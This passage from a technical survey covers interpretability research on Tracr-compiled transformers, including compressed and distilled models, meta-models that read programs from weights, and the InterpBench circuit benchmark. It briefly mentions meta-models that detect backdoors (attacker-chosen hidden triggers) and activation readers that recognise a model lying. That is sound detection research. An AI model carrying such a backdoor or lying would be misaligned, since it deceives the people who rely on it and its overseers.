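How much is lost depends on what the labels are used for. Tracr added the encodings to RASP as annotations. If the compressed model still counts how many tokens are smaller than each one and moves each token to the resulting position, the four lines of the program describe it correctly and only an annotation is wrong. Lindner and colleagues are more pessimistic and write that compressed models may not stay faithful to their programs. Their evidence fits either view, because it shows how the model stores target_pos, not how the model uses it.

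They also suggest that discrepancies like this one could show which representations networks naturally use, without anyone having to reverse-engineer an entire model. That is a reasonable hope, but this experiment gives little evidence about which representations gradient descent tends to produce in general, because it covers one program and training could change only W. The frozen layers forced the model to keep computing something like target_pos, and the narrow stream favored any encoding that saved space.

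A freely trained network can learn to sort without first storing each token's destination, target_pos. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) describes a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, trained to sort lists of numbers. Its heads ended up in two main arrangements. In one, called vocabulary-splitting, different heads handle different ranges of numbers. The other resembles copy-suppression, a mechanism known from GPT-2. Vocabulary-splitting appeared with or without weight decay, the gradual shrinking of weights that many researchers thought was responsible for simple solutions. The comparison with sort_unique is not entirely fair, because this network had no earlier layer in which to compute target_pos.

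Language models also offer some evidence about encodings. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. They found that the model represents this count as a position along a curve in a few dimensions, with a family of sparse features that each cover part of the curve, so the count has neither of Tracr's two encodings. Attention heads then "twist" the curves to estimate the distance to the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues checked their account with causal interventions and also found character sequences that disrupt the counting. The curve makes it more plausible that training would produce an intermediate encoding for target_pos if the encoding were not fixed in advance, although a line-breaking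 mechanism in one language model is very different from a compressed sorting program.

### What layer outputs can and cannot establish

Cosine similarity ignores length, so it is a poor check on numerical variables, whose values are encoded as length. Both working layers of the counting model add a single number to the residual stream. If the compressed model had written 1/3 to frac_prevs where the compiled model writes 1/2, the cosine similarity at that position would have been the same as for a correct answer. That error would show up in the output loss, but a wrong intermediate number in a longer program might go unnoticed.

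A high similarity also doesn't show that the next layer uses the output. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) distinguishes correlational from causal ways of comparing networks, and cites several earlier works in which a network's internal activity was a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. A compressed model might compute target_pos exactly as the compiled model does and still get its answer without using it.

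Low similarity is also ambiguous, because two networks can perform the same computation in different coordinates, as with the rotated compiled model described earlier. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) raises a similar objection to the cosine similarity of weights, which changes when someone merely reorders or rescales a network's neurons. Activation comparisons have related weaknesses and also depend on the choice of inputs. The paper proposes a measure without these defects, but only for a special class of networks, and suggests that a practical equivalent for ordinary networks is unlikely.

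Arbitrary rotations are less of a worry for the sorting model, because its frozen layers still use the compiler's coordinates. A similarity of 0.8 is therefore good evidence that some labelled variable has changed, but not that the algorithm has, since a change along directions that no later layer reads would also lower the score.

Another test is whether a linear map turns one model's activations into the other's. For target_pos, the result depends on the direction. Multiplying the categorical vector by the weights 0, 1 and 2 gives the number, but no linear map turns the number back into the categorical vector, because the entry for position 1 would have to rise from 0 to 1 and then fall again as the number goes from 0 to 2. A test that ran only from the compiled to the compressed model would therefore find a perfect match. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*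 (2026) combines linear similarity in both directions with causal interventions. The interventions generate other implementations of the same algorithm, and two models count as congruent if their implementations are indistinguishable by similarity alone. Models that share an algorithm but differ in its details can therefore be congruent, and the compiled and compressed models may be such a pair.

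### A causal test of the sorting model

An interchange intervention would test directly whether the compressed model uses target_pos as the program does. It replaces an internal activation with its value from another input, then compares the model's new output with the program's output after the same change to target_pos. In the compiled sorting model, target_pos is the only variable the first MLP layer computes, so one can swap that layer's entire output without knowing how the compressed model encodes target_pos.

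The lists 3, 1, 2 and 1, 3, 2 have target positions 2, 0, 1 and 0, 2, 1. If the model runs on the first list but receives the target positions of the second, the program places the 3 at position 0, the 1 at position 2 and the 2 at position 1, so the output should be 3, 2, 1. A model that produces this wrong answer is using target_pos to place its tokens, while one that still returns 1, 2, 3 gets the order from somewhere else, however closely its layer outputs resemble the compiled ones.

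A second intervention could test how the model encodes target_pos. In the list 3, 1, 2, the token 2 has target position 1, and the intervention would replace the MLP output at that token with the average of the outputs for positions 0 and 2. If target_pos is encoded as a single number with evenly spaced values, this average equals the code for position 1 and the model should sort as before. With the categorical encoding, the average is (1/2, 0, 1/2), which is zero in the dimension for position 1, so the 2 should be missing from the middle of the output. The average would also differ from the code for position 1 if the codes lay on a curve.

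Swaps are harder to interpret in a compressed model because the vector for target_pos may overlap with those of other variables. Replacing it can therefore also change what the next layer reads for the tokens or the indices, and an unexpected output could be due to this interference rather than a different algorithm. The test also depends on which inputs are chosen, but this program is small enough to try them all. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 have six possible orders, which makes 30 ordered pairs of different lists, and the program predicts a particular unsorted output for each pair. Researchers have since also used such interventions during training to make a network follow a chosen circuit.

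## Reading programs from the weights of compiled, compressed and distilled models

An interchange intervention can test whether a model follows a given program, but someone has to supply the program first. William Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, his master's thesis at Cambridge, tried to get the program from the weights alone. He trained a meta-model, a network that takes another network's weights as its input, to write out the RASP program that the other network carries out. He did this for three sets of models:

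| | Compiled | Compressed | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Full width | Half width | Half width |
| Compression matrix W | None | Learned | Learned |
| Attention and MLP weights | Set by Tracr | Set by Tracr | Learned |

Distillation means training one network, the student, to reproduce another, the teacher. Here the teacher is a compiled model, and the student has to match the output of every layer as well as the final answer. Baker calls the distilled models "natural", though he notes that an ordinary trained transformer has much more freedom.

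A meta-model needs hundreds of thousands of examples, and nobody has written that many RASP programs, so Baker generated them at random. His generator writes one line at a time, picking one of five operations and filling in the arguments from existing variables, with a preference for recent ones. It then returns the variable with the longest chain of operations behind it and deletes every line that doesn't contribute to the result. The programs have up to 15 lines.

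Many of the programs return the same output whatever the input, for example because they test whether a number between 1 and 5 is less than 6. Baker thought this was tolerable because the meta-model has to identify operations from weights, not behaviour. But it makes compression harder to check, because a compressed model can match a constant output without doing any of the program's computation.

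### Reproducing Tracr's compression

Lindner and colleagues had not released their compression code, so Baker wrote his own. At first he used only the layer loss, reasoning that a model that matches its teacher at every layer should also give the right answers. The compressed models matched their teachers on an average of 70.5% of outputs, with a standard deviation of 45.2 percentage points.

Hardly any of the models had an accuracy near that average. Accuracies between 0 and 100% with a mean of 70.5% have a standard deviation of at most √(70.5 × 29.5) ≈ 45.6, which they reach only if every accuracy is 0 or 100%. So about seven in ten models must have worked almost perfectly, and nearly all the others must have failed completely.

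In the counting program, no layer reads the answer, frac_prevs, after the model has computed it. The layer loss compares the layers' outputs before W compresses them. If W gave frac_prevs a vector of length zero, every layer would still produce the right numbers and the layer loss would not change, but the answer would never reach the residual stream. Baker's plots fit this explanation. With the layer loss alone, the compression discarded the dimensions that hold the program's output. When he added a loss on the output, the compression kept them, and mean accuracy rose to 97.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.4.

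Baker also tried an easier problem with the sorting program. He left the stream at full width and started W at the identity matrix plus some noise. Training only had to remove the noise, but it removed just part of it. He blamed the sparse inputs, because few dimensions of a compiled model are active at a time and most of W gets no correction at a given step. When he fed in random vectors instead of real tokens, W converged to the identity, but accuracy on random programs fell. His final method uses both kinds of input at every step.

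| Layer loss computed on | Output loss computed on | Mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Real tokens | Not used | 70.5% (45.2) |
| Random vectors | Not used | 61.1% (43.1) |
| Real tokens | Real tokens | 97.8% (4.4) |
| Random vectors | Random vectors | 63.9% (38.1) |
| Random vectors | Real tokens | 87% (20) |

The last row shows the final recipe. It has a lower average than the third row, but more than 60% of its models reached 100% accuracy, and the loss of the failed models stayed so high that Baker could discard them early in training.

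The random vectors are dense, and in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features shared dimensions only when they were sparse. Part of Baker's training signal therefore probably worked against superposition. Halving the width may not have required superposition either, since Bereska and colleagues later found only about 12 effective features in a Tracr model with 45 dimensions. Baker didn't measure how much superposition his compressed models contain, and it may be very little.

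The final collection includes only models that were more than 90% accurate and had a loss below 0.05. The loss limit excludes models that only match a constant output. Together, the two conditions also favour programs that are easy to compress. Producing 150,000 compressed models took about 20,000 hours of processor time, or about eight minutes per model, whereas Lindner and colleagues needed one to four hours per model.

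### Folding the matrix into the weights

As described so far, a compressed model still contains the compiler's weights, with W placed between them and the stream. A meta-model could read the program from those weights and ignore W. Baker therefore multiplied W into the weights. In the notation used above, where a layer reads hWᵀ and writes its result times W, the replacements are

W_QK → Wᵀ W_QK W  W_OV → Wᵀ W_OV W

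W₁ → Wᵀ W₁    W₂ → W₂ W.

This doesn't change what the model computes, because reading and writing are linear and one can carry out the multiplications in advance. Baker checked numerically that both versions give the same outputs. (His listing also multiplies the bias of the first MLP layer by the matrix. This must be a slip, because the model adds that bias after it has read from the stream.)

If a neuron in the compiled counting model reads only tokens:x, its incoming weights are one nonzero number and 13 zeros, and the position of the nonzero number identifies the variable. After folding at width six, the incoming weights are a multiple of the six-number vector for tokens:x, and probably none of them are zero. Identifying the variable now requires comparing this column of weights with others to see which use the same direction.

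Those directions also differ between models. For any rotation R of the narrow stream, WR works exactly as well as W, because (WR)(WR)ᵀ = WWᵀ. The same program therefore corresponds to infinitely many sets of folded weights, and two training runs can end at different ones.

Folding mixes the dimensions of the residual stream, but it can't mix the MLP neurons because a ReLU acts on each one separately. In a distilled model, even the compiler's neurons are gone, because training sets the weights on both sides of every neuron.

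### Compiled models and two figures of 73%

Baker's meta-model for compiled models uses the GPT-2 architecture, has 774 million parameters and was trained from scratch. It reads the weights in blocks of up to 512 numbers, in the order the compiled model uses them, and predicts the whole program at once. Each line of the program consists of five tokens: the operation, three arguments (some may be empty) and the name of the result. Swapping two lines often doesn't change what a program does, so Baker sorted the lines by their depth in the computation and broke ties alphabetically.

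After training on about 900,000 models, the meta-model predicted 73.04% of tokens correctly on new programs, but got only 0.4% of programs entirely right. At that token accuracy, even a five-line program of 25 tokens would be entirely right only about once in 2,600 attempts if errors were independent.

The meta-model had the most trouble with elementwise operations. When two operations don't depend on each other, Tracr can run them in parallel and put their neurons side by side in one MLP layer, with no boundary between them. In a typical example, the meta-model missed three elementwise operations, each in the same layer as the MLP part of an aggregate. It also confused similar functions, such as different comparisons. A missing line shifts all later lines, which then count as wrong too, so token accuracy can understate how much of a program the meta-model has recognised.

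The information needed to separate merged operations is still present in a compiled model, because each operation writes to its own dimensions. Baker notes that one could write an exact decompiler for Tracr's output by hand, but that it would be useless on any other transformer. (He describes a method by Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, as such a decompiler. In fact they train specially constrained transformers that can be turned into programs afterwards.)

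Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, got much further with compiled models. They trained a meta-model on about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines. It reads each weight matrix as one token and predicts each token of the program from the weights and the program tokens before it. On 1,000 new programs, it reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the original, meaning that they gave the same outputs for the same inputs.

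This 73% is a share of programs, while Baker's is a share of tokens. Thurnherr and Riesen's programs average perhaps 34 tokens. If errors were independent, a meta-model would need to get about 96% of tokens right to reproduce 26% of these programs exactly. Shorter programs probably explain part of the improvement over Baker, and writing one token at a time probably explains more. Baker had proposed this but ran out of time to try it.

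Exact reproduction can be too strict a test. In one of Thurnherr and Riesen's examples, the original program takes the absolute value of a count and the reproduction replaces negative values with zero. Counts are never negative, so both functions give the same lookup table, and nobody could tell from the table which one the programmer wrote. Functional equivalence can be too lenient, because it doesn't compare a program's intermediate steps. About 60% of the random programs gave the same outputs on 1,000 test inputs as at least one other program in the set, although only about 5% were textual duplicates. A meta-model can therefore produce an equivalent program that describes a different mechanism.

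Thurnherr and Riesen studied only compiled models. They suggested compressed models as a next step towards learned weights. Baker had tried compressed models a year earlier.

### The three sets compared

| | Compiled | Compressed | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program tokens correct | 73.0% | 66.4% | 60.2% |
| Programs fully correct | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Programs with over 90% of tokens correct | 13.3% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
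| Programs with over 70% correct | 58.4% | 38% | 8.4% |
| Programs with over 50% correct | 95.4% | 87% | 88.9% |
| Models in the collection | about 900,000 | 150,000 | 71,000 |
| Parameters of the meta-model | 774 million | 377 million | 377 million |

Token accuracy falls by six or seven points at each step. Compression may not explain the first drop, or learned layers the second, because each collection is also much smaller than the previous one, as the last two rows show. Baker had found even 300,000 compiled models too few to keep a meta-model from overfitting (memorizing its training examples).

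Overfitting was worse on the compressed models. The error of a 377-million-parameter meta-model on new programs rose from the start of training. Baker tried smaller meta-models, down to 10 million parameters, which overfitted less but were no more accurate. He eventually returned to the larger size and added a lot of noise to the weights the meta-model reads. He suspected that the randomness of training W makes every compressed model unique and so easy to memorize, but could not tell whether this or some flaw in the data explains the lower accuracy.

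*Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) suggests how much such differences can matter. Atkinson trained 60,000 image classifiers, each to recognise one of 1,000 kinds of object, and a meta-model that guesses the object from a classifier's weights. The right object was among the meta-model's top ten guesses 47% of the time. He then added copies of the classifiers with their neurons reordered, which changes the weights but not the behaviour. With up to 400 copies of each classifier, the figure rose to 86%. Baker wanted to do something similar but knew of no method for transformers. Attention heads do make this harder, but random rotations of the residual stream would have worked, since Tracr models have no layer norm to interfere with them.

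Rotations would also allow a better experiment, which is to train a meta-model on full-width compiled models after rotating each stream at random. These models would look tangled but contain no superposition. If accuracy fell to 66% on them as well, the drop on compressed models would not be due to variables sharing dimensions. A second control, training the smaller meta-model on only 71,000 compiled models, would measure the effect of having less data. The thesis reports neither, though both would have taken little effort because they require no compression or distillation.

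Baker considered 60% on the distilled models impressive and took it as a sign that transformers repeatedly develop the same basic components from random starting points. But the distillation loss, unlike the loss in ordinary training, required each student to match its teacher layer by layer, so it is hardly surprising that the same intermediate results recur.

It is also unclear how much of the 60% comes from the weights. Some tokens are easy to guess, such as the empty arguments that follow from the choice of operation, and Baker gives no score for a meta-model that ignores the weights and always writes a typical program. On the distilled models, about 80% of programs scored between 50% and 70%, compared with 49% on the compressed and 37% on the compiled models. The share of programs above 50% is slightly higher for distilled than for compressed models, but almost no programs from distilled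 models got high scores. Educated guessing would produce a pattern much like this, although a meta-model that reliably finds only the coarse features of a program might do so too.

Atkinson reordered the neurons of his classifiers without moving their connections to match, which scrambles what a classifier does but leaves the overall statistics of its weights intact. His meta-model got worse, but with one layer scrambled it was still far better than chance at naming the object the classifier had originally learned to recognise. So it relied partly on statistics of the weights and partly on something closer to the computation. The same test would help in interpreting Baker's meta-model for distilled models. If that meta-model scored nearly 60% on scrambled weights, it would hardly be reading programs.

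### Meta-models since the thesis

Meta-models do better when the question is simpler. *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (Langosco et al., 2023) trained one on about 4,000 small image classifiers, some of which had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the classifier give an answer the attacker chose. The meta-model detected backdoors with more than 99% accuracy when the triggers resembled those in training, and had some success with other kinds of trigger. Atkinson mentions that Langosco also worked with colleagues on generating RASP code from compiled models.

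This approach faces two obstacles with language models. Thurnherr and Riesen's meta-model had about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it read, and a ratio anywhere near that rules out large models. A meta-model also has to learn from models whose programs are known. *Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability* raises this second objection to weight-to-code experiments, which work only because a compiler produced the training examples, and suggests single layers or attention heads as more realistic targets.

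Much of the later work reads activations instead of weights. *Meta-Models* (2024) describes language models trained to answer questions about another language model's activations. These models could also recognise lying, which they hadn't been trained to do. Activation oracles, which the essay recommends, work in a similar way. They are easier to train and question than a network that reads weights, but they don't produce a program to run and compare with the model.

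Other researchers have worked with such programs without a learned reader. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) constructs programs in a RASP dialect from examples of accepted and rejected inputs, without using any weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recover programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way, by rewriting each model as a program and cutting it down. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains against a compiled teacher, as Baker did, but distils compiled programs into a pretrained language model. The paper claims to be the first, to its authors' knowledge, to distil Tracr models, but they evidently did not know of the 71,000 in Baker's thesis.

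## Trained networks made to follow compiled circuits

Baker's distilled networks had to reproduce their teachers' layer outputs, so they were tied to how the compiler encodes each variable. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) set a looser requirement in *INTERPBENCH*. They trained transformers from random weights until swapping the output of a chosen head or MLP layer had the same effect as the matching swap in a compiled model. They call the results semi-synthetic because gradient descent sets the weights but a program determines which component does what. They considered the linear compression of Lindner and colleagues insufficient because components that are zero in the compiled model stay zero in the compressed one.

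### Interchange interventions as a training signal

In the interchange intervention on the sorting model described above, the base input b was 3, 1, 2, the source input s was 1, 3, 2, and the right answer after the swap was 3, 2, 1. Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Gupta and colleagues credit to Geiger and colleagues, turns such answers into training targets. At each step, it picks a component V of the compiled model, makes the swap in both models and penalizes the difference between their outputs:

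L_IIT = Σ Loss(C(b, s; V), T(b, s; Π(V))).

C and T are the outputs of the compiled model and the trained network after the swap, and Π(V) is the part of the trained network matched with V. The sum runs over pairs of inputs. Gupta and colleagues match each compiled MLP layer with the MLP layer at the same depth, and each compiled head with a randomly chosen head in the same layer.

This loss doesn't constrain how the network stores a variable. If a sorting network switched target_pos from a categorical to a numerical encoding, the swaps would still have the right effects, and this MLP layer would still compute target_pos. The labels therefore remain correct under the kind of change that made the compiler's annotations wrong for the compressed sorting model.

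However, the labels are less specific. In the counting program, frac_prevs, swapping the output of the first MLP layer only has to produce the source's answer. A network meets this requirement whether its MLP layer computes is_x or passes on the whole token and the attention head then picks out the x's. The swaps also replace a head's entire output, so they don't determine how much of the head's work depends on where it attends and how much on what it copies.

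### Components without a counterpart

IIT never swaps a component that has no counterpart in the compiled model, so such a component can do part of the work unnoticed. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three nodes that should compute 3x + 2, where only one node belongs to the circuit. Suppose that the matched node A outputs x, a later node B outputs 2A, node C always outputs 2, and the network returns the sum. For the base input 1 and the source input 5, the swaps give:

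| Node swapped | A | B | C | Output | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 5 | 10 | 2 | 17 | 17 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Swapping A gives the right answer because B recalculates its output from the new value. This network would get a perfect score under IIT, although B contributes twice as much of the 3x as A.

Strict IIT (SIIT), the version that Gupta and colleagues developed, adds a strictness loss:

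L_strict = Σ Loss(y_b, T(b, s; U)),

where U is a component without a counterpart and y_b is the correct answer for the base input. Swapping U should leave the answer unchanged, so the 13 in the third row now costs something. Node C still escapes, because its output is the same for every input. A third loss compares the network's ordinary output with the correct answer.

The two intervention losses partly conflict. In a test on four tasks, setting the strictness weight to half the value of the other weights worked best on average. A lower strictness weight gave unmatched components more influence, and a higher one made the matched components follow the program less closely.

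### The 86 models

InterpBench contains 86 models, and 85 of them follow circuits compiled with Tracr. GPT-4 wrote the RASP programs for 26 of these, and the other 59 programs come from a collection called TracrBench. The last model follows a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand in the language model GPT-2 small. The circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". Gupta and colleagues matched each step of the simplified circuit with an entire layer of a six-layer network.

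The handmade circuit also shows why the researchers wanted models with known circuits. When they swapped components in GPT-2 small itself, some heads outside the published circuit affected the answer more than some inside it, so a method that disagrees with that circuit could be right.

The main evaluation uses 16 of the Tracr-derived models. Their tasks include computing frac_prevs, removing repeated tokens, and classifying tokens by how often they occur. The trained networks have up to four heads per layer, while the compiled models usually have one or two. Each head in the trained networks is half as large. The frac_prevs network has eight heads and two MLP layers, but only one head and one MLP layer belong to the circuit.

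Training continued until a network scored 100% on two measures over a separate set of inputs. The first, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of matched swaps after which both models give the same output. The second, a strict version of the first, is the share of swaps of unmatched components that leave the output unchanged. Training usually took between one and eight hours on a single GPU.

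### How well the circuits hold up

Gupta and colleagues also trained the same networks without the strictness loss, and components outside the circuit then often affected the output. With the loss, swapping any single component outside the circuit changed at most 1% of the outputs in 14 of the 16 models. The worst case was frac_prevs, at 9%, even though it had a strictness weight of 10 and no other task had more than 1.

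Replacing a component's output with its average gave similar results, but replacing it with zero did not. In the model that compares the shares of opening and closing tokens so far, half of the unmatched components changed at least 75% of the outputs when set to zero. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. Components that contribute a constant value would explain at least part of the difference. In the three-node network, node C's average is 2, so using the average changes nothing, but setting C to zero changes the output from the correct 5 to 3.

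The unmatched components can't all be supplying constants, because outputs changed when Gupta and colleagues replaced them all with their averages at once. Accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%, and one of the lowest scores came from a model that only has to return its input. For frac_prevs, no answers were within 0.05 of the original output, 29% were within 0.1, and about 84% were within 0.25, which is a wide margin for a number between 0 and 1. The circuit evidently can't count the x's accurately without the other components, although removing any one of them does little harm.

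Gupta and colleagues suggest that changing so many components at once produces activations that never occur in normal use. Another possibility is backup behaviour, in which some components take over when others fail. They addressed this in the 69 models they added after the main evaluation, where the strictness loss swaps a random selection of unmatched components together, each with probability one half. The resulting intervention accuracies were mostly above 99.9%.

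### How realistic the models are

To measure realism, Gupta and colleagues compared their models with naturally trained transformers, which learned the same task from examples alone. One comparison covers the distribution of weights in the output matrix of the first MLP layer, in models for frac_prevs. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.

The other comparison uses ACDC, an automated circuit discovery method by Conmy and colleagues. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. Gupta and colleagues took the components that ACDC rejected, replaced them with their averages, and measured the remaining accuracy at different thresholds. A high correlation means two models lose accuracy at similar thresholds.

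| Compared with naturally trained models | Compiled | IIT | Strict IIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence of weight distributions, frac_prevs | 6.87 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Correlation of accuracies, average of 5 tasks | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The compiled models do far worse on both measures. Plain IIT does slightly better than strict IIT on both, though Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a claim. The realism therefore seems to come from learning the weights by gradient descent, not from the strictness loss. These figures come from networks made for the comparison, the same size as the compiled model and with no spare heads, so they apply only indirectly to the released networks.

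The distribution of weights is a rather weak test of realism. Shuffling the entries of a weight matrix would ruin the computation without changing their distribution. Conversely, the rotated compiled model described earlier would probably come much closer to a trained model on this measure.

The comparison with ACDC is more informative because it tests an interpretability method on both kinds of model. ACDC found the known components at least as well in the compiled model as in the semi-synthetic one on almost every task. Tests on compiled models alone may therefore make such methods look better than they are.

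### Comparing methods of circuit discovery

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main models to compare five methods. They scored each method by the area under its ROC curve, which is the probability that the method ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Subnetwork probing, a competitor of ACDC, uses gradient descent to learn a mask that keeps as few components as possible while preserving the output. Conmy and colleagues had found the two methods about equally good on a handful of tasks. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better than the version of subnetwork probing that masks components (p-value about 0.0004, effect size 0.742). The effect size is the probability that ACDC scores higher on a random task than subnetwork probing does on another random task, with ties counting half.

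(The paper names the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, which would give a p-value of about 0.02 for this effect size and 16 tasks. The reported p-values fit the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead, which compares two methods task by task.)

The conversion from components to connections probably puts subnetwork probing at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues counted a connection as found if the method selected the components at both ends, so subnetwork probing could not reject an unused connection between two components of the circuit. A version that masks connections directly came much closer to ACDC, with an effect size of only 0.541.

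Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing a connection, did worst. A variant that averages the gradients over several points was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues found that their models had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained to 100% on both intervention accuracies, and suggest that this hurt subnetwork probing and ordinary EAP. If so, the ranking partly reflects how they made the models, and a gradient-based method might fail on InterpBench for a reason that doesn't apply to language models. That would weaken their argument that a method which fails on InterpBench will not be faithful on a language model.

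Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, reran the five methods on 16 test models, 15 of them from InterpBench. ACDC's lead in their results depended on how they drew the ROC curves. When they used every available threshold, ACDC had the highest median score, 0.979, compared with 0.848 for subnetwork probing on components. Ordinary EAP scored 0.960, ahead of both versions of subnetwork probing. When they instead compared circuits at ten fixed sizes, the averaged variant of EAP came first, followed by two new methods of their own, with ACDC behind them.

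A method can also score this high while making many errors, because the median circuit contains only 5.7% of a model's connections. When Tan and colleagues limited each method to the number of connections in the true circuit, a median of 71% of ACDC's selections were correct, and it found a median of 56% of the circuit. Although these networks are small and each performs a single task, the best methods still missed around two fifths of a typical circuit.

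### Later networks built the same way

One of Tan and colleagues' new methods trains a graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of a graph, to predict which connections of an unfamiliar transformer belong to its circuit. The network learns from transformers with known circuits, so they needed more of them. They took 30 programs from TracrBench and tried to train a transformer for each with strict IIT. One program didn't compile within the time limit, and 21 transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left eight. InterpBench had already used 59 of TracrBench's programs, so the remaining ones may have been harder. Even so, strict IIT evidently doesn't work reliably on every program that Tracr can compile.

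The existing collection also turned out to be less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues found one defective model and dropped another 48 because each had the same circuit as one of eight models they kept. They count 84 Tracr-derived models in all, which therefore contain at most 36 different circuits. (Gupta and colleagues count 85, perhaps because one task, removing consecutive duplicates, appears in both of their lists.)

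Much of the duplication probably comes from programs that apply one function, such as the sine, the square or the factorial, to every token. Each needs only a single MLP layer, so the models have the same circuit even though they compute different functions. A circuit at this level specifies which components do the computation but not what they compute.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* used strict IIT to train 100 different networks to follow each of six programs. All six programs decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four begin by sorting the list, and the other two look for duplicates. The networks had two to six layers, two to eight heads and residual streams between 32 and 2,048 dimensions wide, and all were more than 96% accurate.

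Networks that followed the same program had high congruity, a measure that combines linear similarity with interventions. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and duplicate-finding programs. The training losses compare only outputs, so they did not directly require similar activations. A program therefore seems to affect a network's activations in a recognizable way, even across large differences in width and weights. However, all these networks learned from compiled teachers, so the result may not extend to networks that find an algorithm on their own.

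### Realistic weights without superposition

Gupta and colleagues consider networks with known circuits a good test for sparse autoencoders. A successful autoencoder should recover the values of the circuit's variables. But they did not run this test on InterpBench. Each of its models performs only one small task, and they expected too few features for superposition to appear.

This fits Bereska and colleagues' finding that transformers trained from scratch on reversal and sorting had no superposition. The naturally trained models in the realism tests performed similarly small tasks, so they probably had little or no superposition either. Even a perfect imitation of such a model would be a poor test of whether an SAE can separate overlapping features.

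A model can therefore have either realistic weights or superposition without having the other. The compressed counting model has overlapping directions but keeps the compiler's weights. A semi-synthetic network for the same program has only learned weights, but its variables may not need to overlap.

The narrowest sorting networks in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* may be an exception. With lists of ten numbers, categorical encodings of the tokens, the indices, the target positions and the sorted list would take 40 dimensions, but these networks have only 32. We can't tell from the width alone whether they store some variables in overlapping directions, reuse dimensions between layers, or encode a variable as a single number, as the compressed sorting model seems to do with target_pos.

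Gupta and colleagues suggest two ways to make such models more useful for testing SAEs. One is to match variables with subspaces instead of whole heads, which would give an SAE known directions to find. The other is to train a single network to implement many circuits, so that it has more features to store.

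## Several known circuits in one network

A single small program usually has too few rarely active features to need superposition, so Gupta and colleagues suggested training one network on many circuits.

According to *The Ball and the Box*, a readout along a random direction picks up interference of order √(k/d) when k features are active in d dimensions. As a rough estimate, suppose 100 programs with ten one-dimensional variables each share 250 dimensions, a quarter of the number Tracr would use. If all 1,000 variables were active, the interference would be about 2, twice the value of a fully active feature. If only one program runs, ten variables are active and the interference is about 0.2, small enough for a threshold to remove.

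If exactly one program runs at a time, though, the network can avoid interference by using the same ten dimensions for every program and keeping a separate record of which program is running. The meaning of each direction then changes with the program. The kind of superposition that Elhage and colleagues described is more likely if several programs sometimes run at once.

### Circuits trained into shared MLP layers

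Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, trained transformers to follow several circuits at once. They wanted neurons that respond to unrelated tasks, which researchers call polysemantic. They used four tasks:

- deciding at each position whether the parentheses so far are balanced
- deciding whether there are more left than right parentheses
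- blanking out a letter that repeats the one before it, so that a a b c c a becomes a _ b c _ a
- blanking out any letter that has occurred before, so that a a b c c a becomes a _ b c _ _

InterpBench has versions of the two letter tasks, but Anders and Garriga-Alonso designed new circuits by hand. They split each algorithm into steps simple enough for one attention head or one MLP layer. The balance check, for instance, adds 1 for each opening parenthesis and subtracts 1 for each closing one. It then tests whether the running total has ever been negative and whether it is now zero.

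To combine tasks, Anders and Garriga-Alonso put a task number in front of every input and reserved one attention head for reading it. The circuits share MLP layers but have separate attention heads. The combined network is only as wide and as deep as the largest single-task network requires. They trained it with a modified version of strict interchange intervention training. Gupta and colleagues had updated the weights separately for each of the three losses, because a single combined update worked less well. Anders and Garriga-Alonso got the combined update to work by making the optimizer discount earlier gradients more quickly.

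The evidence that circuits share a layer comes from the intervention test. Training is meant to produce a network in which swapping a shared MLP layer's output has the right effect on every task. A layer that passes this test must contribute to each task, but it could use separate groups of neurons, one for parentheses and one for letters. Anders and Garriga-Alonso ran out of time to check whether any neurons were polysemantic, and they didn't train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the models. They also noted that if an SAE failed to find the expected steps, the cause could be either the SAE or the training that was supposed to put the steps there.

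The training may even have prevented the sparsity that superposition needs. In the program that supplies the right answers, every circuit runs on every input, and the task number only selects which result to output. Suppose the base input is a string of parentheses, the source is a string of letters, and training swaps a shared layer. The right answer is what the parentheses circuit would produce if it had read the letters as parentheses. (The tasks use the same token numbers, and a letter without a counterpart becomes a random parenthesis.) To match this, the shared layer apparently has to compute the parentheses variables on letter inputs too, so combining the circuits this way adds features without making any of them rare.

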